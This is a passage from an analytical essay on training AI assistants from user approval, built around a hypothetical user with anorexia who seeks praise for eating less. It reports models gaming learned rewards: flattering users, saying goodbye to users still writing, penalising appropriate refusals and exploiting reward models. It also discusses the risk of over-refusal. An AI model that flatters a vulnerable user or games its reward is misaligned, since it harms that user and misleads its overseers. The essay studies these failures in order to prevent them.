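But these customers were mistaken about facts. The mathematics behind the method assumes that a person's preferences stay fixed and only her predictions can be wrong. In the human study, the researchers fixed participants' preferences by telling them what to look for. Ruth may correctly predict what restriction will do to her body and welcome the result. If a simulator showed her that she lost weight after the praise, she might rate the praise higher.

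Hindsight therefore helps most if Ruth recovers, or at least comes to resent the illness more. If the disorder persists, her later rating may repeat the first one, and the developer may trust it more because it came later. The developer could simulate a recovered Ruth instead, but would first have to choose whose judgement counts.

The delay also has to be long enough for the harm to appear. Liang and colleagues add up a person's benefits over time, with each step counting γ times as much as the one before. They show that if the rater sees N steps ahead, the later steps she misses can account for at most γ^(N+1) of the largest possible difference between two outcomes. If each step is a day and γ is 0.99, a rater with a week of hindsight could miss up to 92% of that difference, and one with a year of hindsight up to about 2.5%. A simulated week might include Ruth's relief at the praise and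 little of the harm.

Developers could also ask real users again later. *Stayin' Aligned Over Time* (2026) argues for collecting judgements over time, because a single rating can mislead when consequences come late. The answers would also depend on when users are asked. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk describe recorded preferences as an average over the states people are in when they rate. Suppose Ruth prefers praise 80% of the time when she values the illness and 20% of the time when she resents it. If she values it on three of every four evenings when she opens the app, her ratings will favour praise 65% of the time. If she spends half her life in each state, asking at random times would lower that to 50%. But a message asking her to reconsider last week's praise would also remind her of it, and people who had stopped using the app might never answer.

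A long-term measure can also be the wrong one. In *What we're optimizing ChatGPT for* (2025), OpenAI says that it changed how it uses feedback after the GPT-4o update and is working to measure usefulness over the long term. It also says that it looks at whether people return daily, weekly or monthly. Returning may show that an assistant is useful, but Ruth might return every night for praise.

### Approval as one signal among several

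Meta's two accounts of training on user reactions show what can happen when approval is given more or less weight. *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback* weighted helpfulness at 0.7 and safety at 0.3, then tried weights of 0, 0.1 and 0.3 for predicted "love" reactions. It tested the three resulting assistants with real users, over at least a million messages each.

The lower love weight increased hearts by 9.7%, and the higher one by 28%, though the larger increase was only from about 0.10% to 0.128% of replies. The assistants became more cheerful, and the biggest gains came in role-play, relationship support and companionship. But average helpfulness scores fell by 4% with the lower weight and 16% with the higher one.

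The model also learned to say goodbye more often. Users often left a heart at the end of a pleasant conversation, so replies containing "bye" were twice as likely as average to have received one. The share of replies containing the word rose from 0.72% to 2.0% with the lower weight and 2.8% with the higher one. In some conversations the most heavily optimised assistant repeatedly said goodbye to a user who was still writing. Both love-trained assistants also asked about half as many follow-up questions as the original. The drop in questions matters for Ruth, because the careful reply ends by asking whether she can talk to someone tonight.

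The love model also penalised refusals, including appropriate ones, and filtering its training data barely helped. The researchers relied on the safety model to correct for this. But they trained for safety on prompts designed to provoke harmful replies, and for love on messages from ordinary users. Ruth's message looks ordinary, so such a system might well have judged replies to it by the love score alone.

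Nie and colleagues, who trained Meta's chat characters, decided that models of user signals were "unsuitable for direct optimization". They found four biases:

- Users often gave no thumbs-up to a clarifying question and saved it for the final answer, so the model undervalued questions.
- Users tended to press thumbs-up at the end of a conversation, where flattery and good wishes are common.
- The ratio of positive to negative ratings varied between uses such as romantic role-play and image generation, so the model could predict approval from the topic without judging the reply.
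- The model paid too much attention to how satisfied the user had seemed earlier in the conversation.

This is why the team used such models only to help rank candidate replies, then trained the assistant to imitate the best ones. Approval still has some influence on which replies are chosen, but only among those a model has already written.

On users' messages, the reward model preferred the twelfth version's replies to the previous version's 70.7% of the time, but a live test found no real gain in engagement. The team therefore now treats a preference rate above 65% as a warning that the assistant has learned to exploit the reward model. Such a limit would curb exploitation of any learned score, including one trained on Ruth's approval. But neither the limit nor correcting all four biases would make that score a better measure of which replies help her, because she would still like the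 praise.

### Mixing scores or setting a limit

When a developer adds weighted scores together, a high enough approval score can outweigh a poor safety score. To prevent this, the developer can set a hard constraint that rejects every reply below a safety pass mark, then choose the remaining reply with the highest approval score. The scores below are invented, and the pass mark is 0.7.

| Reply to Ruth | Approval | Safety | Sum | Score under the constraint |
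|---|---|---|---|---|
| Praises her for eating less | 0.80 | 0.40 | 1.20 | Rejected |
| Asks about her day, without praise | 0.35 | 0.80 | 1.15 | 0.35 |
| Suggests talking to someone she trusts | 0.20 | 0.90 | 1.10 | 0.20 |

The praise wins when both scores count equally. The constraint rules it out, and the reply that asks about Ruth's day has the highest approval of those left. Her feedback still helps choose among the safe replies, and she may be a good judge of which one feels less like a lecture. Weighting safety more than 1.125 times as much as approval would also work here, but a pass mark is more reliable because a still more pleasing reply could overcome the extra weight.

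*From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions* (2025) describes a softer limit that OpenAI uses in training. One model scores safety and another scores helpfulness, and a reply with a safety score of zero gets no reward, however helpful it is. A safe alternative to what the user asked for can still get a high helpfulness score, so training rewards more than refusal. Multiplying the two scores would have this effect. But if the developer multiplied approval by safety in the table, the praise would still score highest, at 0.32 against 0.28 and 0.18. A soft limit protects Ruth only if the safety model scores the praise as seriously harmful.

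A hard constraint also depends on the safety model. If that model scored the praise at 0.75, the praise would pass and win easily, because approval alone decides among the replies that pass. Borderline replies got past the filters in much the same way in Williams and colleagues' simulations. A higher pass mark would catch more borderline replies but also reject more ordinary encouragement.

The paper on the love experiment suggests a constraint as future work, but its version would require a high helpfulness score before love could count. That might stop needless goodbyes, though it would help Ruth only if the annotators who defined helpfulness had marked praise for restriction as unhelpful.

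### Weighting by context

A developer could also give approval less weight in conversations that contain vulnerability cues. Suppose 100 vulnerable users choose between a validating reply and a careful one, and 80 choose the validating reply. Halving the weight of every rating in these conversations changes the weighted totals from 80 and 20 to 40 and 10. A reward model that detects the cues would still learn a four-to-one preference for the validating reply, though from weaker evidence.

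The developer has to reduce the weight of approvals for the validating reply in particular. If each of those counts as w, the careful reply leads only when

80w < 20

so w must be below a quarter. Even that may not change the assistant much. In the earlier worked example, the assistant gave the validating reply 10% of the time before training. With w at exactly a quarter, the reward model has no preference and the rate stays at 10%. To bring it down to 1%, w would have to be about 0.075, which is close to discarding the approvals altogether.

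A developer would need a reason to choose a particular weight. One possible basis is how many users would later change their minds. Among patients with anorexia who first rejected the need for hospital admission, 41% accepted it two weeks later. If the same share of the 80 users changed sides, the careful reply would lead by 53 to 47. This only illustrates the calculation, since the 41% doesn't directly measure reactions to chat replies.

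The careful reply leads only if those people are counted as choosing it. If the developer instead reduced the weight of the 80 approvals by 41%, the validating reply would still lead by 47 to 20. The careful reply's lead of 53 to 47 would also disappear if three of the 20 people who first chose it changed their minds too. A lead that small would cut the rate of validating replies only from 10% to about 8%.

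Weighting by context misses the same cases as filtering, but its mistakes do less harm, since the assistant still learns something from a good reply whose weight is wrongly cut to a quarter. The developer can also limit the reduction to replies that praise restriction. Ruth's ratings of a cover letter and her approval of a reply that took her loneliness seriously would then count in full. If she had saved an instruction not to congratulate her for eating less, the developer could use it to set the weight of her own ratings without inferring a diagnosis.

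### Why corrections for bad ratings don't fit

Engineers have many ways to give unreliable ratings less weight, but most look for ratings that disagree with the rest. *Reliability-Weighted Direct Preference Optimization* (Luo, Kesireddy and Vallepu, 2026) describes one of the newest methods, which first trains a model on all the comparisons without weighting them. It then gives each comparison a weight from 1 (trust it) through 0.5 (ignore it) to 0 (reverse it), lowering the weight when the model strongly contradicts the recorded choice.

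The method works well on random errors. When the researchers flipped 30% of the labels, a model trained with their method won 55.1% of comparisons against a model trained on the original labels, while an ordinarily trained model won 34.5%.

The method assumes, however, that most comparisons are right. Among the 100 vulnerable users, a model that uses cues would first learn that people like them prefer the validating reply. The 20 careful choices would then look like errors, and the method might give them less weight or even reverse them. Luo and colleagues acknowledge that errors tied to particular features can undermine the first step even when they are a minority. In their simulations, the method's own error was higher when the wrong comparisons were tied to features (0.526) than when they were random (0.381), although it still did better than ordinary training.

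If the reward model couldn't read the cues, the correction would go in the right direction only because most users happen to prefer the careful reply, which would make the 80 approvals stand out. The same method would also overrule a minority of users in recovery who were upset by congratulations on dieting that most people enjoyed.

Other methods assess the annotators. *Reliability-Aware LLM Alignment from Inconsistent Human Feedback* (Huang, Zong and colleagues, 2026) estimates each annotator's reliability from how well their choices fit with everyone else's. It also gives each comparison a consistency score of 1 minus the entropy of the votes (a measure of how evenly they split). The score is 1 if five equally reliable annotators agree and about 0.03 if they split three to two.

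Five people who all valued restriction could agree on the praise and give it a perfect score. Their agreement would show that they share a preference, not that the praise is good for them. If Ruth were the only such person on a panel of five, her disagreement about food would lower her single reliability score, which also applies to her ratings of everything else. The method also needs several people to judge the same pair of replies, but Ruth's log has one rating from one person.

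Training only on labels that raters agree on doesn't always improve a reward model, even with ordinary raters. Nie and colleagues had three annotators judge each comparison. A reward model trained only on unanimous choices predicted agreed preferences with 70.9% accuracy, compared with 71.0% for one trained on a single randomly chosen label per comparison.

Consistent bias in ratings also seems to do more harm than random error. In *Approximating Human Preferences Using a Multi-Judge Learned System* (2025), researchers trained a model to predict human ratings from several AI judges' scores, then corrupted the ratings in different ways. The model tolerated some random noise but did worse when raters consistently scored too high or too low, and worse still when they used only a narrow part of the scale.

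### Trusting thumbs-down more than thumbs-up

Trusting complaints more than compliments is appealing because users may reward flattery with a thumbs-up, while a thumbs-down often points to a real fault. KTO, the training method in Williams and colleagues' simulations, supports this rule.

This would help if vulnerable users disliked harmful replies and other users were too generous with praise. With users like Ruth it fails, because they also dislike the careful reply. Suppose again that 100 users rate each reply, with 80 approving of the praise and 20 approving of the careful reply. If every thumbs-down counts k times, the odds of approval are

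praise: 80 / (20k) = 4 / k

careful reply: 20 / (80k) = 0.25 / k

A larger k lowers the odds for both replies, but the praise has 16 times the odds of the careful reply whatever k is. Ignoring thumbs-up would be no better, because the careful reply has 80 complaints and the praise has only 20.

A developer could trust complaints that a reply praised restriction and discount complaints about careful replies. This would change how replies are ranked, but it would also hide real faults, since some careful replies are condescending.

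A developer could check for those faults directly in careful replies that users disliked. Nie and colleagues used an AI judge to flag a preachy tone in their chat characters' replies, and the share it flagged fell from about 25% to under 18% over 15 versions. If a similar judge found that a reply had lectured Ruth, her thumbs-down should keep its full weight. If it didn't, she may have objected only to the missing praise, and the developer would have a better reason to give her rating less weight.

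## Labels from clinicians, people in recovery and written rules

If Ruth's rating isn't enough on its own, someone else has to decide which reply was better, and they need a standard to judge by. Treatment is the obvious source, because therapists regularly have to answer patients who value their anorexia.

### How therapists respond to a valued illness

Motivational interviewing is a style of conversation for people who are unsure whether to change. The therapist asks open questions, reflects back what the person says, and tries to draw out their own reasons for changing. Gregertsen and colleagues contrast this with warning or lecturing patients about their health, which may lead them to defend the illness. They also cite research finding that smokers who weren't thinking of quitting took in less information about the harms. So even an accurate list of medical risks would probably do little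 for Ruth.

The Maudsley model, a therapy for adults with anorexia, uses this style. In the first four sessions, patients write about how they think anorexia helps them, then begin to question those benefits. They also look at how it has affected other things they value. A patient who cares about friendship might notice that she now avoids her friends whenever a meal is involved. She has then identified a harm herself, without the therapist having to argue that anorexia is harmful.

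Enhanced cognitive behavioural therapy (CBT-E) is based on the idea that people with eating disorders judge themselves too much by their weight and shape. Patients may also write to anorexia as a friend and as an enemy, but Gregertsen and colleagues say that they usually don't do this until sessions 10 to 17. They worry that by then the earlier advice about eating may have been wasted on someone who never wanted to change. Specialist supportive clinical management combines a return to normal eating with supportive conversation but doesn't explore what the illness means to the patient, so Gregertsen and colleagues worry that it may give her useful tools she doesn't want to use.

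If they are right, the Maudsley model should work better than the other two, but the trials don't show that it does. *An exploratory examination of executive functioning as an outcome, moderator, and predictor* describes Australia's SWAN trial, in which researchers randomly assigned 120 adults to one of the three treatments. All three groups improved significantly, with no significant difference between them. Groups of about 40 are too small to rule out a modest difference, though a very large one is unlikely.

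A German trial of 242 women compared focal psychodynamic therapy, another therapy that addresses ego-syntonic beliefs early, with CBT-E and usual care. *Recent developments in treatments for eating disorders* reports that among the more underweight women, those who had CBT-E had regained more weight by the end of treatment. *Recent advances in psychological therapies for eating disorders* indicates that all three treatments were equally effective by follow-up. The same review estimates that only about 30% of people with anorexia who start outpatient CBT-E recover by the end of it.

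Motivational methods on their own have even weaker support. Fetahi, Søgaard and Sjögren (2022), in *Estimating the Effect of Motivational Interventions in Patients with Eating Disorders*, reviewed 13 studies. *Treatment escalation for people with anorexia nervosa* cites a recent meta-analysis, apparently this review, that found no significant effect on patients' motivation, which these methods are meant to change. The studies differed so much in design that the true effect remains unclear. An earlier review of reviews, *Effectiveness of Motivational Interviewing on adult behaviour change*, found no evidence of high or moderate quality for using the method in eating disorders.

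The best argument for this style is that patients seem to tolerate it. *Psychological Treatments for People With Severe and Enduring Anorexia Nervosa* describes two trials that compared the Maudsley model with supportive management. Both treatments helped, but in one of the trials patients found the Maudsley model more acceptable and credible, and more of them completed it. That matters for an assistant because Ruth can close the app at any time. But these patients had months of sessions with a trained person, and nobody should expect one well-judged reply to treat anorexia. A developer can reasonably borrow the style to avoid reinforcing the illness and keep the person talking.

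### A guide for labelling replies

The three treatments have enough in common to support a short guide for people who compare replies to someone like Ruth:

1. Reject any reply that praises, encourages or helps with restriction, whatever else it contains.
2. Prefer a reply that recognises what the person gets from the behaviour, such as a feeling of control, without agreeing that the behaviour is a good way to get it.
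3. Prefer a reply that asks about the person's own experience, including any costs they have mentioned and other things they care about.
4. Mark down a reply that argues, threatens, recites risks or talks to the person as a diagnosis.
5. Prefer a reply that suggests a manageable step toward support from another person and leaves room to continue. If there are signs of a medical emergency or suicidal thoughts, urgent help comes first.

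Suppose the assistant has written two replies to Ruth's request for congratulations. One is "Well done! Most people don't have your willpower, and you should be proud of today." The other is "It sounds as though today mattered a lot to you. I don't want to congratulate you for eating less, because I'm worried about you. What was the rest of the day like? Is there someone you trust who you could talk to tonight?"

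The second reply ranks higher under the guide. Its opening sentence is the hardest part to judge, because acknowledging that something mattered to Ruth is close to approving of it. "Today mattered to you" describes her feeling, while "you should be proud" endorses what she did. Raters will need several borderline examples, and they won't always agree about them.

The developer also needs comparisons in which neither reply praises restriction. If raters only compare praise with a lecture, they will choose the lecture every time, and the reward model may learn that people should get lectures. Comparisons between a lecture and a warm, curious reply would teach it to distinguish the two.

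### What clinicians' labels add

The best-documented programme of this kind is OpenAI's, described in *Strengthening ChatGPT's responses in sensitive conversations* (2025). More than 170 psychiatrists, psychologists and primary care doctors contributed over several months. Some wrote ideal replies to mental health messages, while others rated replies from different models or advised on the approach. OpenAI also wrote detailed guides to desired and undesired behaviour, which it used to teach the model and to track its performance.

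Clinicians then compared the updated GPT-5 with the older GPT-4o on difficult conversations. Separately, an automated grader scored the updated GPT-5 and the August 2025 version against OpenAI's guides.

| Area | Replies clinicians reviewed | Drop in undesired replies since GPT-4o | Automated score, August version | Automated score, updated version |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Psychosis, mania and other severe symptoms | 677 | 39% | 27% | 92% |
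| Self-harm and suicide | 630 | 52% | 77% | 91% |
| Emotional reliance on AI | 507 | 42% | 50% | 97% |

The clinicians found a smaller improvement than the automated scores showed, but their results are probably more informative. The automated scores measure how well the model follows guides that OpenAI also used to train it, so they can rise even if the guides are wrong. The clinicians could use their own judgement, but their results are relative, so a 39% drop in undesired replies could leave many or very few.

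Pairs of clinicians agreed on whether a reply was desirable 71–77% of the time. How good this is depends on how often they would agree by chance, which kappa corrects for. If they marked half of the replies as undesirable, chance agreement would be 50% and kappa would be about 0.42 to 0.54. If they marked a fifth as undesirable, chance agreement would be 68% and kappa would be about 0.09 to 0.28.

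Some of this disagreement might be error, which a majority vote can reduce. If there is a right answer and every clinician independently has the same chance of giving it, that chance must be about 85% for two clinicians to agree 74% of the time. A majority of three would then be right about 94% of the time. A vote helps much less if clinicians disagree because they belong to different schools. For example, one might want to explore what Ruth values in restriction, while another might want to move straight to getting her to eat. The majority label then only reflects which school supplied more raters, and the trials give no strong reason to prefer one school.

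OpenAI did not cover eating disorders in October 2025, although it had already said in *Building more helpful ChatGPT experiences for everyone* that it was recruiting clinicians who specialise in them. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 — August Updates* (2026) does cover them, and describes stricter rules for users OpenAI believes may be under 18. OpenAI trained the model on additional safety data for teenagers, set boundaries around eating disorders and body image, and added difficult tests based on real conversations. On the tests for teenagers, the new models did not differ significantly from their GPT-5.5 predecessors.

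Starting with teenagers is sensible because eating disorders often begin in adolescence. But Ruth is nineteen, so the stricter rules wouldn't apply to her unless the system misjudged her age.

#### A benchmark marked by clinicians

In May 2026 the American company mpathic released a set of tests that includes mPACT-ED, a benchmark for eating disorders. Clinicians wrote conversations of several turns, which Wang and colleagues describe as ranging from early symptoms to severe illness. Clinicians also scored the replies, judging whether a model detected the risk, assessed its severity correctly and responded well. They marked helpful and harmful behaviours separately within each reply. More serious scenarios count for more in the final score, according to mpathic's *New AI Benchmarking Reveals Leading AI Chatbots––Including Claude, ChatGPT, and Gemini* (2026).

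The models mpathic tested did worse on eating disorders than on the other two areas, suicide risk and misinformation. The technology news site GeekWire reports that scores clustered around a neutral baseline. Claude Sonnet 4.5 had the best overall score and the fewest harmful behaviours. GPT-5.2 did well on supportive behaviour but was also the most likely to give harmful or risky information. Anthropic and OpenAI have since released much newer models, so the ranking is out of date.

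The GPT-5.2 result shows why a clinician shouldn't give a reply just one good-or-bad label. A supportive reply can contain dangerous advice, and a single label doesn't record which part the clinician objected to. A reward model trained on that label might learn to penalize warmth when the fault was in the advice.

Danielle Schlosser, a psychologist and co-founder of mpathic, told Axios (*AI chatbots struggle with subtle mental health cues*, 2026) that almost all the models struggled with subtle signs of risk and that their advice tended to get worse in long conversations. This could help explain why a model can do well on single requests, as Claude Opus 5.5 did in Anthropic's own test, and still miss an eating disorder that emerges over twenty messages framed as fitness or self-discipline. Mpathic sells its services to AI companies whose models it may test, so it has an interest both in finding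 problems and in staying on good terms with its customers.

Few specialists also seem to be doing this work. Ellen Fitzsimmons-Craft, for example, co-wrote Wang and colleagues' paper, was one of the experts Winecoff and Klyman interviewed, and publicly endorsed mpathic's tests. Her expertise is a good reason to consult her, but the three sources are less independent than they appear.

#### Should specialists do all the rating?

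In *Chatbots Are Dangerous for Eating Disorders* (Psychiatric Times, 2025), the psychiatrist Allen Frances and a student co-author argue that eating disorder specialists should conduct the human feedback training of chatbots, and that "reality testing" should replace sycophancy. Using specialists is reasonable for conversations like Ruth's, but reality testing needs care. If it means telling her that her pride is a symptom, that confrontation may make her defend the illness.

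Specialists are most valuable if they see things that users miss. The closest evidence comes from the WellnessBot trial, whose participants accepted harmful replies but never rated them individually. *Generative AI for eating disorders* (2025) compared chatbots' answers with replies from an online eating disorder community. Every chatbot gave some harmful answers, including ones that promoted the illness or favoured weight loss. Neither study had patients and clinicians score the same replies on the same scale, so it is unknown how much their ratings would differ.

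### What people in recovery can judge

Someone who has recovered from anorexia may notice things that a clinician doesn't, because she may remember which kind words made her feel understood and which ones she took as encouragement because she was ill. General raters are a poor substitute because they may overestimate how much patients care about looks, as healthy students did when they answered a questionnaire as if they had anorexia. These raters might approve of a reply that reassured Ruth about her appearance and ignored everything else.

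A recovered rater also comes closest to reflective judgement, because she has both wanted the praise and lived with the consequences. But she is a different person from Ruth. People who recovered after firm treatment may favour firmness, and those it drove away are less likely to be in the group. Some people in recovery may now hate the illness so much that they find any acknowledgement of its benefits dangerous. Winecoff and Klyman interviewed people with professional or advocacy expertise because they thought such people could identify broad patterns. This is a fair reason, but patients might identify different harms.

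Rating conversations could harm raters who are in recovery. Winecoff and Klyman cite interview evidence that repeated exposure to weight-loss advertising revived unhealthy fixations in people who had been getting better. Rating hundreds of conversations about restricting food might do the same. A developer could reduce the risk by using invented conversations, keeping sessions short, letting raters skip anything without losing pay, and providing a clinician they can talk to, although some people would still be wise to decline the work.

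For each pair of replies, recovered raters could say which one they would have preferred when they were ill and which one they think is better now. Comparing the two answers would give a rough estimate of how much the disorder affects approval, which a log of thumbs-up ratings can't provide. Memory is unreliable, especially for states of mind that people have worked hard to leave behind, so a developer should treat the first answer as tentative evidence.

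Users who are still ill should have a say too. A sensible division of work is for clinicians to decide what a reply must never do, for people in recovery to judge whether it is likely to feel patronising, and for current users to choose, through their ratings, among the replies that pass.

### Turning written rules into reward

Clinicians and people in recovery can't label millions of replies, but they can agree on written rules for an AI model to apply, as in Constitutional AI. The model can choose between two replies or grade a single reply against the rules, in which case the training program uses the grade as part of the reward. The reward doesn't have to include Ruth's approval.

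OpenAI updated its Model Spec, which sets out how its models should behave, in October 2025. The update made it more explicit that models should respect users' real-world relationships and pay closer attention to indirect signs of self-harm. The Model Spec also contains principles for teenagers, which OpenAI has turned into stricter policies on eating disorders.

Anthropic's constitution takes a broader approach to wellbeing. Askell and colleagues write that relying on Claude is acceptable when the person would endorse that reliance on reflection, which is close to the standard of reflective judgement. They also warn against training a model to follow a rigid rule of recommending professional help whenever a conversation turns emotional, because it might learn to put protecting itself ahead of helping the person.

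How the rules combine matters as much as what they contain. Sentio's *Are Large Language Models Clinically Safe in Mental Health Crises?* describes a checklist that four licensed clinicians wrote for replies to people in crisis. A reply should acknowledge the risk, express empathy, encourage the person to seek help, give specific resources, and invite the person to continue. Raters applied the checklist consistently, with a kappa of 0.775. But a reply could score five out of five by congratulating Ruth on her willpower, mentioning that eating too little carries risks, suggesting a doctor and a helpline, and asking how she felt. The checklist suits the emergencies it was written for, but for Ruth a developer would have to add a hard constraint against praising her for restricting food.

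The grader will also make mistakes, and Wang and colleagues' grading model tended to underestimate risk. The assistant may drift toward the harms that the grader misses, as happened with the filters in Williams and colleagues' simulations. Clinicians would therefore need to check new samples throughout training.

#### Whether the lesson carries over

Written rules can't cover every conversation, so their value depends on whether the assistant applies what it learns from them to new situations. In *Teaching Claude Why*, Kutasov and colleagues (2026) found encouraging signs that models can do this. In experiments on older Claude models, training a model to advise people on ethical dilemmas reduced its own misbehaviour to about zero on a test of fictional dilemmas. Training on documents about Claude's constitution and stories of AIs behaving well also helped. Training directly on cases like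 those in the test improved the test score but not the results of separate audits.

Jack Lindsey, who works on interpretability at Anthropic, is less optimistic. In *Interpretability team priorities update* (2026), he writes that alignment training "often generalizes poorly" and that attempts to shape Claude's character often change its behaviour only in narrow contexts. The failure of direct training in Kutasov and colleagues' experiments is an example of this, so the two accounts are compatible. Together they suggest that training an assistant on thousands of labelled pairs about praise for eating less might teach it to avoid only that praise. The developer should also train it on explanations of why such praise is harmful, though nobody has shown that this works for eating disorders.

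The mpathic results offer a weak real-world comparison. GPT-5.2, which came out after OpenAI's work with clinicians on suicide and self-harm, was the best model at avoiding harmful replies about suicide but the most likely to give harmful information about eating disorders. Its supportive manner may have carried over to eating disorders better than its caution did. But other models also did worse on eating disorders than on suicide, so the subject may be harder.

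A developer could test this by training an assistant on conversations about anorexia, then evaluating it on conversations with people who enjoy a manic episode or take pride in overwork. If the assistant stops praising food restriction but still praises someone for going without sleep, it has learned the examples but not the reason behind them.

### If replies turn cold and users leave

Critics can object that experts disagree about the best reply, so a developer who follows them will settle for cautious replies that offend nobody on the panel. Blanket refusals would be the worst outcome because, as Wang and colleagues point out, refusing questions about food or appearance can treat ordinary concerns as illness and deny people useful help. But current models seem to refuse rarely, at least on this subject. The three models Wang and colleagues tested flatly refused only 0.04% of the time.

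Experts also disagree about less than it seems. Clinicians may argue about how much to explore the benefits of anorexia, but none of the treatments described here involves congratulating a patient for restricting. The developer can strictly enforce a rule against such praise and leave more freedom where experts differ, for instance by accepting several styles of reply as equally good.

In 2026, OpenAI tested giving the model summaries of safety-relevant context about self-harm and harm to others, and found no meaningful difference in users' preferences in everyday chats. This suggests that most users wouldn't mind the extra caution, but Ruth might, because she would be one of the few people who got different replies.

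She could then go elsewhere. Frances and his co-author describe chatbots on Character.AI that promoted anorexia and discouraged users from seeking professional help. Similarly, according to Winecoff and Klyman, when Instagram restricted searches for hashtags that promoted eating disorders, users invented new spellings, and those who adopted them took part more actively and endorsed the material more.

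The more often the old assistant gave harmful replies, the more users would have to leave to cancel the benefit of the change. Suppose a careful assistant gives harmful replies to 5% of vulnerable users' requests, and those who leave switch to a worse tool that gives them to 90%. If the old assistant gave harmful replies 64% of the time, as in the earlier worked example, about 69% of these users would have to leave to cancel the benefit. If it gave them 10% of the time, about 6% would be enough.

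The objection is therefore a weak defence of an assistant that often praises restriction, but a much stronger argument against making an already careful assistant stricter. It also gives the developer a practical reason to care about tone, since the simulated users in Eshuijs and colleagues' experiments preferred questions to warnings. If the assistant turns down Ruth's request and then asks about her day, she is more likely to still be using it when she wants to talk about something else.
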